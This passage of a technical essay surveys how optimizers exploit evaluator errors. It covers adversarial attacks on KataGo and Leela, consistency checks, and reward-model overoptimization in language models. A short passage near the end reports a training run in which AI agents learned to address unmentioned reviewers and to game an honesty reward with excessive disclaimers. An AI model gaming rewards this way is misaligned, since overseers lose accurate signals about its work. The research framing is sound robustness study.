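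*Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) tested KataGo on endgame puzzles that an exact solver can handle. The hardest were 22 composed problems and 22 modified versions that separate the contested areas more clearly. Easier positions came from having the solver play some of the problems to the end and from taking subsets of one problem. The table shows how often a strong KataGo network chose a correct move.

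| Test set | Positions | Network alone | With 100 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 22 | 58% | 74% |
| Modified problems | 22 | 62% | 77% |
| Positions from perfect games | 126 | 94.3% | 98.3% |
| Subsets of one problem | 371 | 99.6% | 99.7% |

The same network's error rate ranges from 0.4% to 42%, depending on who chose the positions. This is partly because the easier positions often have four to ten winning moves, while the composed problems have only one or two.

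More search did not fix some of the errors. In one original problem, KataGo still gave every move less than a 40% chance of winning after more than 200,000 visits, although one of them wins. In a modified problem, it found a winning move after about 1,600 visits but later switched to a losing one. Husna and Müller found that the network could not tell the winning and losing moves apart in that problem. Perfect play wins by only half a point in the original and modified problems, so a small misjudgment of territory can lose the game, even though it involves far fewer points than the loss of a large group.

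### How often a chess program contradicts itself

Even without proven answers, researchers can detect errors by finding positions that must have the same value but get different scores from the evaluator. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) found such differences in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modeled on AlphaZero. They gave it 400 search nodes per position, which is enough for superhuman play.

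The tests used four changes to a position that should leave its value the same. Two produce an equivalent board, either by exchanging the players' colors or, when there are no pawns or castling rights, by rotating or reflecting the board. The other two play a move, either the only legal one or the one Leela recommends, since an evaluation that assumes best play should not change when the player makes the best move. The table shows how often the scores before and after a change differed by more than each threshold, on a scale from −1 to +1.

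| Change | Positions | > 0.05 | > 0.1 | > 0.25 | > 0.5 | > 0.75 | > 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated or reflected board | 200,000 | 20.2% | 6.1% | 0.6% | 0.09% | 0.02% | <0.01% |
| Recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% | <0.01% |
| Forced move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% | <0.01% | <0.01% |
| Exchanged colors | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.07% | 0.01% | <0.01% | 0% | 0% |

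Large differences are rare but much more common than a normal curve would predict. If the differences followed a normal curve with 19.5% above 0.05, as in the second row, about one in ten billion would be above 0.25, but for Leela one in 500 was. The positions are probably a mixture of many quiet ones that Leela scores consistently and a few sharp ones where its score can be badly wrong. Estimating the tail from the typical difference would miss the sharp ones almost entirely.

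In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move that allowed White a mating attack. After the move, it gave Black no chance of winning.

If two scores for the same value differ by 1.0, at least one of them is wrong by at least 0.5. Matching scores can still both be wrong by the same amount. An evaluator that wrongly judges a group safe in every rotation of the board would pass a rotation test, and an evaluation that stays wrong for ten moves would pass the recommended-move test. Consistency checks therefore underestimate the error tail, and they are especially likely to miss the persistent, shared mistakes that self-play leaves uncorrected.

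These rates also depend on which positions were tested, and none was measured on the positions that Leela reaches when it plays itself. The 200,000 boards in the first row were artificial, with four randomly placed pieces for each player and no pawns. The others were middle-game positions from master-level human games.

Such errors also occur without self-play. Fluri and colleagues ran the same tests on Stockfish, including a version whose evaluation function was designed by human experts, and found failures of every type. When they reduced that version's search from about 4.1 million nodes to 81,000, the share of rotated or reflected boards whose evaluation differed from the original board's by more than 0.5 rose from 0.4% to 6.9%. The neural-network version's rate was 1.8% at 81,000 nodes. The researchers take this as slight evidence that search contributes more to consistency than a well-trained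 evaluation function does.

### Search reduces the failures slowly

To see how much additional search helps, Fluri and colleagues repeated the recommended-move test on Leela with different amounts of search.

| Search nodes | > 0.05 | > 0.1 | > 0.25 | > 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.9% | 32.9% | 11.2% | 3.2% |
| 100 | 31.5% | 7.7% | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| 400 | 19.5% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| 1,600 | 10.5% | 1.0% | 0.06% | <0.01% |
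| 3,200 | 6.5% | 0.5% | 0.03% | <0.01% |

Searching the first 100 nodes made differences above 0.5 about 46 times rarer, which suggests that most of the network's large errors are local. Increasing search eightfold, from 400 nodes to 3,200, made failures only 3 to 6.6 times rarer, depending on the threshold. If this trend continued, making failures 100 times rarer would take about 160 to 6,000 times as much search.

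Leela still had at least one difference above 1.0 in the sample with 800 nodes, but none above 0.75 with 1,600 or 3,200. Failures that large could occur at the higher node counts but be too rare to have appeared in the sample.

### Random sampling and deliberate search

Sampling random positions measures how often errors occur under one distribution. Fluri and colleagues also searched for errors deliberately, using a genetic algorithm that starts with 1,000 random pawnless boards and scores each by how much Leela's evaluation changes when the board is rotated by 180 degrees. The algorithm then selects boards with large changes, exchanges pieces between pairs of them, and makes small random alterations. It restarts after at most 20 generations and stops once it has examined 50,000 boards. Leela searched 1,600 nodes for each evaluation.

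| Method | > 0.05 | > 0.1 | > 0.25 | > 0.5 | > 0.75 | > 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 15.0% | 3.8% | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% | 0% |
| Genetic algorithm, first run | 8.9% | 3.7% | 1.0% | 0.2% | 0.09% | 0% |
| Second run | 8.8% | 3.8% | 1.2% | 0.5% | 0.2% | <0.01% |
| Third run | 8.5% | 3.7% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.08% | 0% |

Small disagreements became less common and large ones much more common, with almost no change in frequency at 0.1. Under random sampling, about 1 in 1,500 disagreements above 0.05 was also above 0.75. In the genetic algorithm's three runs, the proportion was between 1 in 106 and 1 in 44.

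Whether Leela appears more or less reliable on the genetic algorithm's boards depends on the size of the errors counted. Differences above 0.05 were about 0.6 times as common there as in the random test, but differences above 0.75 were 8 to 20 times as common. A tester therefore can't estimate the error rate under deliberate search by multiplying the random rate by a single safety factor. A random test measures the common small errors well, but they are poor evidence about the large errors that a determined search will find.

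The exact ratios are less certain than the change in the distribution's shape. A rate of 0.01% is only about five boards in 50,000. Boards in later generations descend from earlier ones, so the 40 to 100 large failures in each run may be variations on fewer distinct mistakes. Part of the drop in small differences could also come from a difference in method, since the genetic algorithm used only one rotation, while the main random test took the largest difference among several transformations.

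The boards were also synthetic. The algorithm could place pieces anywhere and did not have to reach a board from the opening against an opponent trying to win. It also optimized disagreement directly, like the error-seeking policies of Dann and colleagues, whereas a chess program optimizes its chance of winning. The experiment is good evidence that these errors exist and that an optimizer can find them, but it doesn't show that any player could produce them in a game.

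### Adding meaningless stones in Go

In *Are Alpha Zero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (2022), Lan, Zhang and colleagues stayed closer to real games by taking positions from game records and adding either one meaningless stone or one of each color. A stone counted as meaningless if KataGo, using 800 visits, estimated that playing it changed the winning chances by no more than 10 percentage points compared with passing. The stones also had to be inside territory that one player already controlled. Three amateur players who looked at a sample quickly agreed that the stones were meaningless in 90% of cases.

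In 99% of the games, there was a position where adding a single stone made the winning chance estimated by KataGo's network, without search, wrong by at least 50 percentage points. With up to two added stones, there was such a position in every game. Errors of at least 70 points occurred in 94% of the games with up to two added stones.

These are percentages of games, not positions. The attack succeeds in a game if even one altered position makes the program err, and Lan and colleagues had about 600,000 altered positions to try in an average game. At the 50-point threshold, the attack evaluated an average of about 6,000 positions per game. The attack can therefore succeed in nearly every game even if errors are rare among the altered positions.

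Strength in ordinary play did not predict this kind of robustness. KataGo wins more than 99% of its games against Leela Zero, a Go program related to Leela Chess Zero, but Leela Zero's value network was harder to attack. The attack needed about 37,500 evaluations per game against it, six times as many as against KataGo's, and still succeeded slightly less often. For choosing moves, however, KataGo's network was more robust than Leela Zero's.

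Search made the attack harder. The next table gives KataGo's results on 19 self-play games by AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor. A losing move is one that, by KataGo's estimate at 800 visits, lowers the player's win probability by at least 50 percentage points.

| Visits | Wrong value, up to two stones | Losing move, one stone | Losing move, up to two stones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 84% | 100% |
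| 5 | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| 25 | 89% | 79% | 100% |
| 50 | 58% | 21% | 68% |

With a search of 5 or 10 visits, a single added stone caused a losing move slightly more often than with no search. The program was much harder to fool at 50 visits. The attack on its value estimate used an average of about 1,000 evaluations with one visit and 76,000 with 50. In one example, KataGo failed to capture a large white group after the researchers added two stones elsewhere. The policy network had given the capturing move such a low prior that 50 visits did not find it. Fifty visits is still very little for a Go program, and the researchers did not test the attack against searches of thousands of visits.

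Wang and colleagues object that the altered positions are unrealistic. KataGo's network takes the recent moves as input along with the board, and the added stones imply that KataGo has just played a seemingly poor move. They also point out that anyone who could force an opponent's moves could win more easily, for example by making the opponent resign.

An experiment by Lan and colleagues supports part of this objection. They noticed that the network relies heavily on the last move, so they averaged its move probabilities over the real order of moves and a second order in which the added stones no longer came last. With averaging and no search, adding one stone caused a losing move in 58% of games, down from 84%, and adding up to two stones did so in 89%, down from 100%. The strange history therefore accounts for some of the failures. The rest may come from the board itself, although averaging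 reduces the effect of the history without removing it.

The experiment shows that the program overscores these positions, but not that play would produce them, because the researchers placed the stones themselves. A strong program hardly ever wastes a move inside settled territory while a large group is in danger, so self-play would provide little data on such positions. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that they could not systematically guide a program into them, and suggest training an agent against a particular opponent to do so.

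## Programs trained to reach positions that KataGo misjudges

Wang and colleagues trained an opponent for KataGo that can only place stones or pass, like any other player, so it has to cause KataGo's mistakes through play. They call this program the adversary and the KataGo network the victim. The victim stays fixed throughout, so it can't learn from its losses.

### Training against a frozen opponent

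The adversary works much like KataGo, with a policy network, a value network and a tree search. The main difference is that it trains by playing against the victim instead of itself. It learns only from positions where it is to move, because its task is to beat the victim rather than imitate it.

The adversary's value network predicts who will win when the adversary plays KataGo, while KataGo's predicts who will win when KataGo plays itself. The adversary's network can therefore learn that a certain kind of group is doomed, even if KataGo's network has learned from self-play to treat such groups as safe.

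The adversary's search also uses the PUCT rule only on its own turns. On the victim's turns, it picks a reply at random using the probabilities from the victim's policy network. If a capture works only when the victim overlooks one saving move, an ordinary search that found that move would drop the plan. The adversary's search would keep the plan if the victim's policy network gave the saving move a probability of 1%.

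Anyone with a copy of the program could use this method, because it only has to run the victim's network, not read its weights. It treats the victim as playing without search. A more exact version repeats the victim's full search on each of the victim's turns, which multiplies the computation by the victim's number of visits.

An adversary that starts with random weights loses almost every game to a strong network, which makes learning hard. Wang and colleagues therefore started with an early KataGo network as the victim. Whenever the adversary's win rate passed a threshold, they switched to a later network, and once they reached the latest one they gradually increased its search, up to 131,072 visits per move.

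The first adversary trained this way exploited the scoring rules. It got KataGo to pass while some of the adversary's stones were still in KataGo's territory, so under the usual computer rules that territory did not count. The adversary then passed too, ending the game. It beat the latest KataGo network without search in 99.9% of games, and its training took 0.13% as much compute as KataGo's.

The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing while the result could still change, and the adversary lost all 1,000 of its test games. They trained a new adversary against KataGo with this defense, and that adversary found the cyclic attack.

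### A ring of stones

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the points of a grid. Neighboring stones of one color form a group, and the opponent captures the group by filling every empty point next to it. A group that encloses two separate empty spaces is normally safe, because the opponent can't fill both at once.

Suppose the adversary plays White. It builds a small group, and KataGo surrounds it with a ring of black stones. White then gradually builds a larger wall around the ring, so that white stones lie on both sides of it. KataGo can save the ring by capturing the stones in the middle, breaking through the outer wall or making two safe spaces. Otherwise White fills the last empty points next to the ring and captures all of it, which usually decides the game.

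*Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers' website, describes one game. The adversary at first played mostly near the edges and left the center to KataGo. On move 74 it began to set up the outer wall using stones that had looked dead, and the encirclement took more than 100 further moves. The researchers suspect that KataGo's strength in the center helped the adversary, because it made ignoring moves there seem safe.

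KataGo had many chances to save its ring in such games. Its estimated winning chance usually stayed above 99% until shortly before the capture. In some games the estimate swung wildly before settling on a loss. The adversary's estimates changed much more slowly and were less extreme.

Wang and colleagues tested whether the ring itself mattered by comparing pairs of positions that differed by a single stone, which either completed or broke the ring. The network's internal activity was similar for both positions up to layer 25, but a few parts of layer 26 responded very differently. Later training on cyclic positions changed the same parts in a similar way. This is good evidence that the network processes rings differently from other groups, but it doesn't explain why that leads to the wrong score.

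### Win rates and cost

The adversary used 600 visits a move in all of these games.

| KataGo's visits per move | Passing defense | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 1,048 | 100% |
| None | No | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | Yes | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | No | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | No | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | No | 50 | 72% |

Increasing KataGo's search from 4,096 visits to ten million, about 2,400 times as many, raised its win rate from 3% to 28%. The result at ten million visits comes from only 50 games, so the true win rate could be from about 16% to 42%. A search that long takes more than an hour per move on a high-end home computer, so it is not a practical defense.

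More search did not help the adversary either. It did best with 128 to 600 visits, and larger searches may have made it slightly worse. One possible reason is that its search simulates a victim that doesn't search, so the further ahead it looks, the more it relies on replies that the real victim might not make.

Training the adversary took the equivalent of 2,223 days of computing on one V100, a data-center graphics chip. That is about 14% of the computing used to train the victim, but still far more than a casual opponent could afford.

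The adversary beats KataGo and KataGo beats amateurs, but amateurs beat the adversary. If the adversary had simply become better at Go than KataGo, it would beat amateurs easily. Wang and colleagues looked for this circular pattern in advance as a sign that the adversary was exploiting a specific weakness.

### People can use the attack too

Kellin Pelrine, a strong Go player and one of the researchers, learned the attack by studying the adversary's games and then used it without a computer's help. *Human games*, another page on the researchers' website, records that he won 14 of 15 games against a leading KataGo bot on a public server. Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits per move.

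In one game Pelrine gave the bot a handicap of nine free stones at the start and still won. A professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone handicap in his favor, as Guancha (观察者网) reported in *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). The two results involve different versions of KataGo and different time limits, but they show how little KataGo's strength in ordinary play helps it against this attack.

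The adversary program itself transferred less well. Without further training, it won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, another superhuman program. It won these games even though its search was still predicting KataGo's replies, which often differ from these programs' replies. People have since used cyclic attacks to beat both programs, as well as Sai and FineArt.

### Approximate best responses

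A best response to a player is a strategy that does as well as possible against that player. A player's exploitability is the difference between the best response's expected result and the result when both sides play perfectly. If each side plays Black in half the games and there are no draws, perfect play gives each side 50%. If an adversary wins 97.3% of such games, the victim's exploitability is at least 47 percentage points, out of a possible 50.

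Nobody can calculate a best response in a game as large as Go, but a trained adversary gives a lower limit on the victim's exploitability. It doesn't give an upper limit, because the training might have missed a better attack. If an adversary wins only 5% of its games, the victim might still be easy to exploit.

Timbers and colleagues (2022) developed a similar method, called approximate best response, at about the same time. It also trains an AlphaZero-style program that uses the opponent's policy network in its search, and it gradually increases the opponent's search during training. Wang and colleagues cite its win rates against a private copy of AlphaZero as 90% when the copy used no search and 65% when it used 800 visits a move. They estimate that the copy with 800 visits plays at least as well as a top-200 professional and may be superhuman.

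The two attacks had different victims, so their win rates can't show which attack is better. Together, the results make it less likely that the problem comes from something peculiar to KataGo's training. The attack on KataGo is clearer evidence about superhuman play because KataGo is unquestionably superhuman at the search levels tested.

Both methods take a lot of computation. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) presents MADRID, a method that takes less. It needs no training and searches directly for situations where an existing agent does badly. This can find errors quickly, but a separate test would be needed to show that an opponent could create those situations.

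### Adding the attack to self-play

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting about 0.08% of self-play games from cyclic positions. Players later found other versions of the attack, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent.

In the forum thread *Potential rank inflation on OGS or How To Beat KataGo*, Wu described how the network learned, comparing two successive versions on a position where KataGo had to find a capturing move. The earlier version needed about 5,000 visits to find it and the later one about 500. Both judged the position correctly once the search had visited the move, so most of the search took place before that first visit.

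Earlier networks had a harder problem because they also misjudged the positions that followed. Wu explains that the network first had to learn the later steps, such as continuing to fill the ring's empty points and evaluating the ring as capturable throughout. If the policy network assigns low probability to several moves in a row and the value network misjudges the resulting position, the search might not find the sequence even with ten million visits.

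The original adversary soon stopped working against newer KataGo networks. It won none of 50 games against a network from May 2023 when KataGo used 32 visits a move, and 119 of 2,050 when KataGo used 11. But Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the new networks, and its win rate rose to 47% at 4,096 visits and 17.5% at 100,000. It still used a ring but attacked slightly differently.

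### Testing stronger defenses

In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tseng and colleagues tested three defenses against newly trained attacks. The first was KataGo's own method of adding cyclic positions to self-play, which had been in use for a year or more by then.

Researchers found two ways to beat KataGo's network from December 2023. One was another cyclic attack, and the other, called the gift attack, doesn't use a ring. In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then needs to capture one stone back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the capture. As a result, a dead group of the adversary's comes back to life.

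The gift attack exploits a different kind of error from the cyclic attack. The mistake is only a few moves deep, so search corrects it more easily. The shape also occurs in ordinary games, where the repetition rule usually makes no difference and giving up the stones does no harm. The network had an input that marked moves forbidden by this rule, but it apparently had not learned when the rule mattered. An evaluator can therefore be badly wrong about a familiar-looking position when a detail that rarely matters reverses the position's value.

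Wu added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training in February 2024. Tseng and colleagues then trained an adversary against KataGo's May 2024 network, and the adversary won with a larger, more elongated ring.

The second defense trained a victim and an adversary in turn for nine rounds. In each round, the victim trained until it stopped improving against the latest adversary, and then the adversary trained against the improved victim. Games against the adversary made up 18% of the victim's training, a far larger share than in KataGo's own run, and self-play made up the rest.

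Each new victim quickly learned to beat the previous adversary in more than 95% of games at 256 visits. But the last adversary in the series still beat the last victim in 42% of games at 65,536 visits. Tseng and colleagues also trained a new adversary from an early version of the original, which had not played against the intermediate victims. It won 81% of games when the victim used 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096.

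The third defense changed the type of network. KataGo and the other vulnerable programs used convolutional networks, which gradually combine information from small neighborhoods of points. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local method for judging whether a group is alive, and that this method fails on larger groups. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, whose layers can relate distant parts of the board directly. They estimate that it plays at the level of top professionals with 32,768 visits.

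The original adversary, trained only against KataGo, won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits. After further training, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. The transformer also misjudged cyclic positions on boards as small as 11×11. This is strong evidence that the error doesn't require a convolutional network, although a larger transformer might do better.

The next table gives the results of the new attacks. Its last column compares the compute used to train each adversary, including the earlier versions it was built from, with the compute used to train its victim.

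| Victim | Attack | Adversary's win rate (victim's visits) | Attack cost relative to victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | Cyclic | 47% (4,096); 17.5% (100,000) | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 91% (512) | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 65% (4,096); 27% (65,536) | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, larger ring | 75% (4,096); 56% (65,536) | 9% |
| After nine rounds | Last adversary in the series | 59% (4,096); 42% (65,536) | 26% |
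| After nine rounds | New cyclic adversary | 81% (512); 4% (4,096) | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 78% (65,536) | 467% |

The attack's relative compute in the last row is high because the transformer's training was short and most of the attack's compute went into training the original adversary, which already existed. The high figure doesn't mean that the transformer was hard to attack.

Training against attacks had some effect. The original attack won 72% of games even when KataGo used ten million visits, while networks trained this way lost at most 56% of games to the new attacks when using 65,536 or 100,000 visits. Wang and colleagues found that each gain in win rate took more computing against a network trained on cyclic positions, and they think that much more of this training might make exploiting KataGo require too much computing.

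Making a network more robust can also weaken its play. After nine rounds of training, the victim lost 66% of its games to the KataGo network it had started from when both used 4,096 visits. Someone choosing between the two by ordinary rating would pick the one that is easier to exploit.

The nine rounds also show why one failed attack is weak evidence that a program is robust. Several intermediate adversaries did poorly against the victims they had trained to beat, but the final adversary beat all of those victims. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the earlier adversaries had probably become stuck on weaker strategies.

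The same problem makes some other results hard to interpret. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports that combining convolutional layers with a transformer greatly reduces the success of the existing cyclic adversary. Showing that the network is hard to exploit would also require training the adversary against it and finding that the adversary still fails.

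### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

KataGo has changed a lot since May 2024, the date of the newest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked. KataGo's training site describes a series of stronger networks, and the main run began using transformers for self-play in August 2026. The strongest network listed on the site is a transformer.

The switch to transformers and the higher ratings don't show that the cyclic error is gone. The earlier transformer was vulnerable, and the site bases its ratings on games between KataGo networks, which rarely attack each other this way. The newer networks may be much more robust, since they have learned from far more games and may have seen more cyclic positions. Measuring their robustness would require training a new adversary against them, as Tseng and colleagues did with the older networks.

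### Does KataGo look for these positions?

The attack shows that KataGo makes nearly the largest possible errors on some positions that legal play can reach. It also shows that an optimizer with a different goal can reach those positions in almost every game. These errors can cause harm only if the misjudged positions arise, and the adversary makes that almost certain.

KataGo helps produce these positions, because it chooses half the moves, builds the ring and passes up chances to save it. But its search may not have chosen those moves because of the network's error. If almost every move scores above 99%, the value network gives KataGo little reason to prefer a safe one, so it could let the ring die.

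The win rates don't show whether KataGo's error leads its search toward vulnerable rings or has no effect on which moves it chooses. A better test would compare moves of equal true value, some leading toward a vulnerable ring and some not. If KataGo consistently chose the moves leading toward a ring because it scored them higher, the error would be influencing its search.

The rarity of rings in self-play doesn't show whether KataGo tends to play toward them. Both players use the same network, so when it overrates a position for the player with the ring, the opponent will try to avoid that position, even if the player with the ring would choose it. The adversary is unusual because it chooses to enter positions where KataGo gives it less than a 1% chance of winning.

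### An ordinary exploit or a general weakness?

One could see these attacks as ordinary exploitation. Go is too complex for perfect play, so every program must have weak spots, and an opponent that can practice for millions of moves against an unchanging copy should find some. Few human players would do well under those conditions. KataGo also remains far stronger than people in normal games, and a little training is enough to defend it against any one known attack.

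This view explains why an exploit exists but not why so many programs share it. The cyclic attack works against independently trained programs and against two types of network. It also causes mistakes that an amateur can easily avoid. A program fails one of Tseng and colleagues' tests of robustness if an opponent can make it commit a game-losing blunder that a human would not.

The results after retraining are the best evidence that the weakness is more general. Rings can differ in size, in the shape of the stones inside and in how many empty points each group has left. Human players find that most of these differences don't matter when defending the ring, but a network that has learned to handle one version may still fail on another. Training on more examples reduced errors in similar positions, but the network did not learn a reliable general rule.

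The evidence therefore supports the view that AlphaZero-style Go programs share a weakness that goes beyond a few unlucky positions. It is less clear how far this weakness extends. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs might be unusually vulnerable. Other training methods might also avoid the problem. Training against a varied population of opponents, which neither team tested in Go, would make it less likely that every player shares the same weakness.

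A large part of the remaining problem is the amount of computing needed to find errors. In the nine-round experiment, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computing as training the victims to resist them. Developers can repair a known error with relatively little computing, but Tseng and colleagues' results suggest that a repaired network still has other errors to find.

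## What happens as the optimizer gets stronger

KataGo did better against the cyclic adversary when it searched more, but the adversary got better at exploiting KataGo's errors when it trained more. Both changes made an optimizer stronger, so whether added strength reduces or increases the harm from those errors depends on how the optimizer is strengthened.

### Five kinds of strength

An optimizer can get stronger in at least five ways, and each mainly affects one or two of the four steps from error to harm.

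| Change | Step it mainly affects | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| More candidates from the same source | Generation | More chances to draw a misjudged state |
| A weaker pull toward the prior | Preference | A smaller inflated score is enough to win |
| Proposals trained on the evaluator's scores | Generation and overscoring | Each attempt is more likely to produce a state the evaluator overrates |
| A wider set of possible actions | Generation | States that were out of reach become possible |
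| Better checking against the truth | Commitment | More mistakes come to light before the optimizer acts |

Only better checking adds information the scores lack. The other changes let the optimizer search further using the same scores, which makes it easier to reach both excellent states and states the evaluator misjudges.

The net effect depends on how much more often the program reaches the position and how much less often it misses the mistake. In the earlier example, the flaw harmed one game in a million, and the search missed the mistake one time in ten. If an upgrade makes the program reach the position a hundred times as often but miss the mistake only one time in a hundred, the flaw harms one game in 100,000. That is ten times as many as before, even though the program is better at catching the mistake.

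Increasing the number of visits in tree search makes several of these changes at once. It adds positions to the tree, weakens the prior's influence and extends the search further past each position.

### More candidates from the same source

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe and colleagues (2021) had a language model write many solutions to each grade-school math problem. They trained a second network, the verifier, to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, and used the solution it scored highest as the answer. Accuracy rose up to about 400 solutions per problem and then began to fall. The researchers attributed the fall to larger pools being more likely to contain a wrong solution that the verifier mistakenly scores highly. Accuracy was measured against known answers, so the decline was in the true goal and not just in another model's estimate of it.

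They also let several top-scoring solutions vote on the final answer. Voting worked best among the top 3 to 5 of 100 solutions, and among about the top 30 of 3,200. The vote adds a check when the final answer is chosen, because a wrong solution with an unusually high score now needs others that reach the same wrong answer.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied reward models across a range of optimization strengths. Collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller proxy models on its preferences, optimized a language model's answers against each proxy, and tracked how the gold score changed.

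Let D be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. For best-of-*n*, the gain in gold score followed

D × (*a* − *b* × D),

and for reinforcement learning it followed

D × (*a* − *b* × log D).

The constants *a* and *b* differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy, and larger proxies gave higher peaks. If the proxy's errors were independent normal noise, *b* would be zero in the best-of-*n* formula and the gain would keep growing in proportion to D.

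The best-of-*n* curve peaks at D = *a*/(2*b*) and returns to zero at twice that D, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. Because the divergence grows only with log *n*, returning to zero takes far more draws than reaching the peak. If the peak came at 1,000 draws, the curve would return to zero at about 50 billion under the formula. The researchers checked the formula only up to 60,000 draws.

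A rare, severe flaw gives a very different curve. In the one-in-a-million example, true value peaks at about 16,000 draws and falls below zero at about 350,000. The formula would predict that it falls below zero at about 3 × 10¹⁵ draws. A smooth curve fitted to smaller searches would not predict the fall.

With a correct evaluator, more candidates can only help. In their 2026 theory of post-training, Huang and colleagues show that best-of-*n* then fails to return a best answer with probability at most C*/*n*, where C* is the average over prompts of 1 divided by the base model's chance of giving a best answer. If C* is 6, best-of-*n* with 60 draws fails at most 10% of the time.

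The 2025 regret bound by Huang, Block and colleagues combines a term of this kind with an error term, √(*n* × ε²), where ε is the reward model's root-mean-square error. Ignoring constants and a logarithm, the sum is smallest at

*n* = (2C*/ε)^(2/3).

If C* is 100, this gives about 740 draws for an error of 0.01 and 3,400 for an error of 0.001. An evaluator ten times as accurate therefore justifies only about 4.6 times as many draws. These counts give the best guarantee, but actual performance may peak at a different number of draws.

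Soft best-of-*n*, a gentler version of the method, draws *n* answers and picks one with probability proportional to e^(*s*U). At *s* = 0 all the answers are equally likely, and as *s* grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-*n*. In *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) report that the soft version reduces overoptimization, especially when the reward model is poor.

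Soft best-of-*n* gives less protection against a single very large error. Suppose one of 10,000 candidates in the one-in-a-million example is a bad state with a score of 20. With *s* at 1, soft best-of-*n* still picks the bad state more than 99.99% of the time. With *s* at 0.4, it picks the bad state only 21% of the time, but its other picks have an average true value of only 0.4, compared with 3.45 for the best of 10,000 ordinary states. The paper's theory assumes that scores lie between zero and a fixed maximum, which limits how much one error can affect the choice.

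Aminian and colleagues also use a measure of evaluator error with an adjustable emphasis on large errors:

(1/*s*) × log(average of e^(*s*X²)).

At *s* = 0 it equals the mean squared error, and as *s* grows it approaches the square of the largest error. For the one-in-a-million evaluator, the change is abrupt:

| *s* | Measured error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 1.1 |
| 0.02 | 210 |
| 0.1 | 762 |

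All four figures describe the same evaluator under the same reference distribution. A stronger optimizer needs an error measure that puts more weight on the tail, and the same evaluator can score very well at one setting and very badly at the next.

### A weaker pull toward the starting model

A weaker KL penalty lets the optimizer optimize the scores further. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that adding a penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score. The penalty acted much like stopping training earlier.

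The effect of weakening a penalty need not be gradual. For the one-in-a-million evaluator, the optimal policy's weights of e^(U/β) give:

| Penalty strength β | Share of bad states | Average proxy score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.014% | 0.3 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1.8% | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| 1.33 | 70% | 14.2 | −6.7 |
| 1 | 99.6% | 19.9 | −10 |

Lowering the penalty β from 4 to 2 slightly improves the true value, but lowering it by another third is disastrous. The weight on bad states grows exponentially with 1/β, so it stays negligible at first and then exceeds the weight on all other states.

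A penalty can also get weaker without anyone lowering β. Huang and colleagues recommend periodically resetting the reference, so that the penalty measures divergence from the latest policy instead of the original model. Training methods for models such as DeepSeek's already include these resets. With a fixed reference, the penalty has to be weak for the policy to improve much, so it could not keep the best answers from becoming rare in the researchers' example. With resets, each round can use a strong penalty, and the policy still reaches the best answers over many rounds.

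However, the strong penalties do not keep the policy near its starting point. Four rounds at β = 4, each with a new reference, multiply the original probabilities by e^(U/4) four times, which gives the same result as a single round at β = 1. The table's rows therefore also show what happens after one, two, three and four rounds. Huang and colleagues treat the reward as the true goal, and under that assumption it is an advantage that the policy can keep moving. With a flawed evaluator, this removes a limit on how far the policy can follow the errors.

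The table assumes that training finds the exact optimum. In a real run, the policy has to produce a bad answer before training can reinforce it, so the collapse could come later or not at all.

### Proposals trained on the scores

Reinforcement learning changes the proposals themselves, and its gold-score curve peaks at D = e^(*a*/*b* − 1). Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that it used far more KL divergence than best-of-*n* for a similar amount of optimization. The same KL divergence can therefore correspond to very different amounts of optimization, depending on the method.

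Using a larger language model did not make overoptimization worse in this experiment. Being better at writing answers is different from optimizing harder. A model with 6 billion parameters started from better answers than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimization, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was about the same.

*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang et al., 2026) gives an example of trained proposals from a recent training run at Anthropic. The company rolled the run back after its agents learned to address reviewers whom their instructions never mentioned. The agents had also learned to game a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers.

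### Retraining the evaluator

If training leads the optimizer to answers that are unfamiliar to the evaluator, developers can try to update the evaluator as training proceeds. The direct way is to ask people to compare answers from the current model, but this is slow and expensive. Two recent methods update the evaluator without new human labels.

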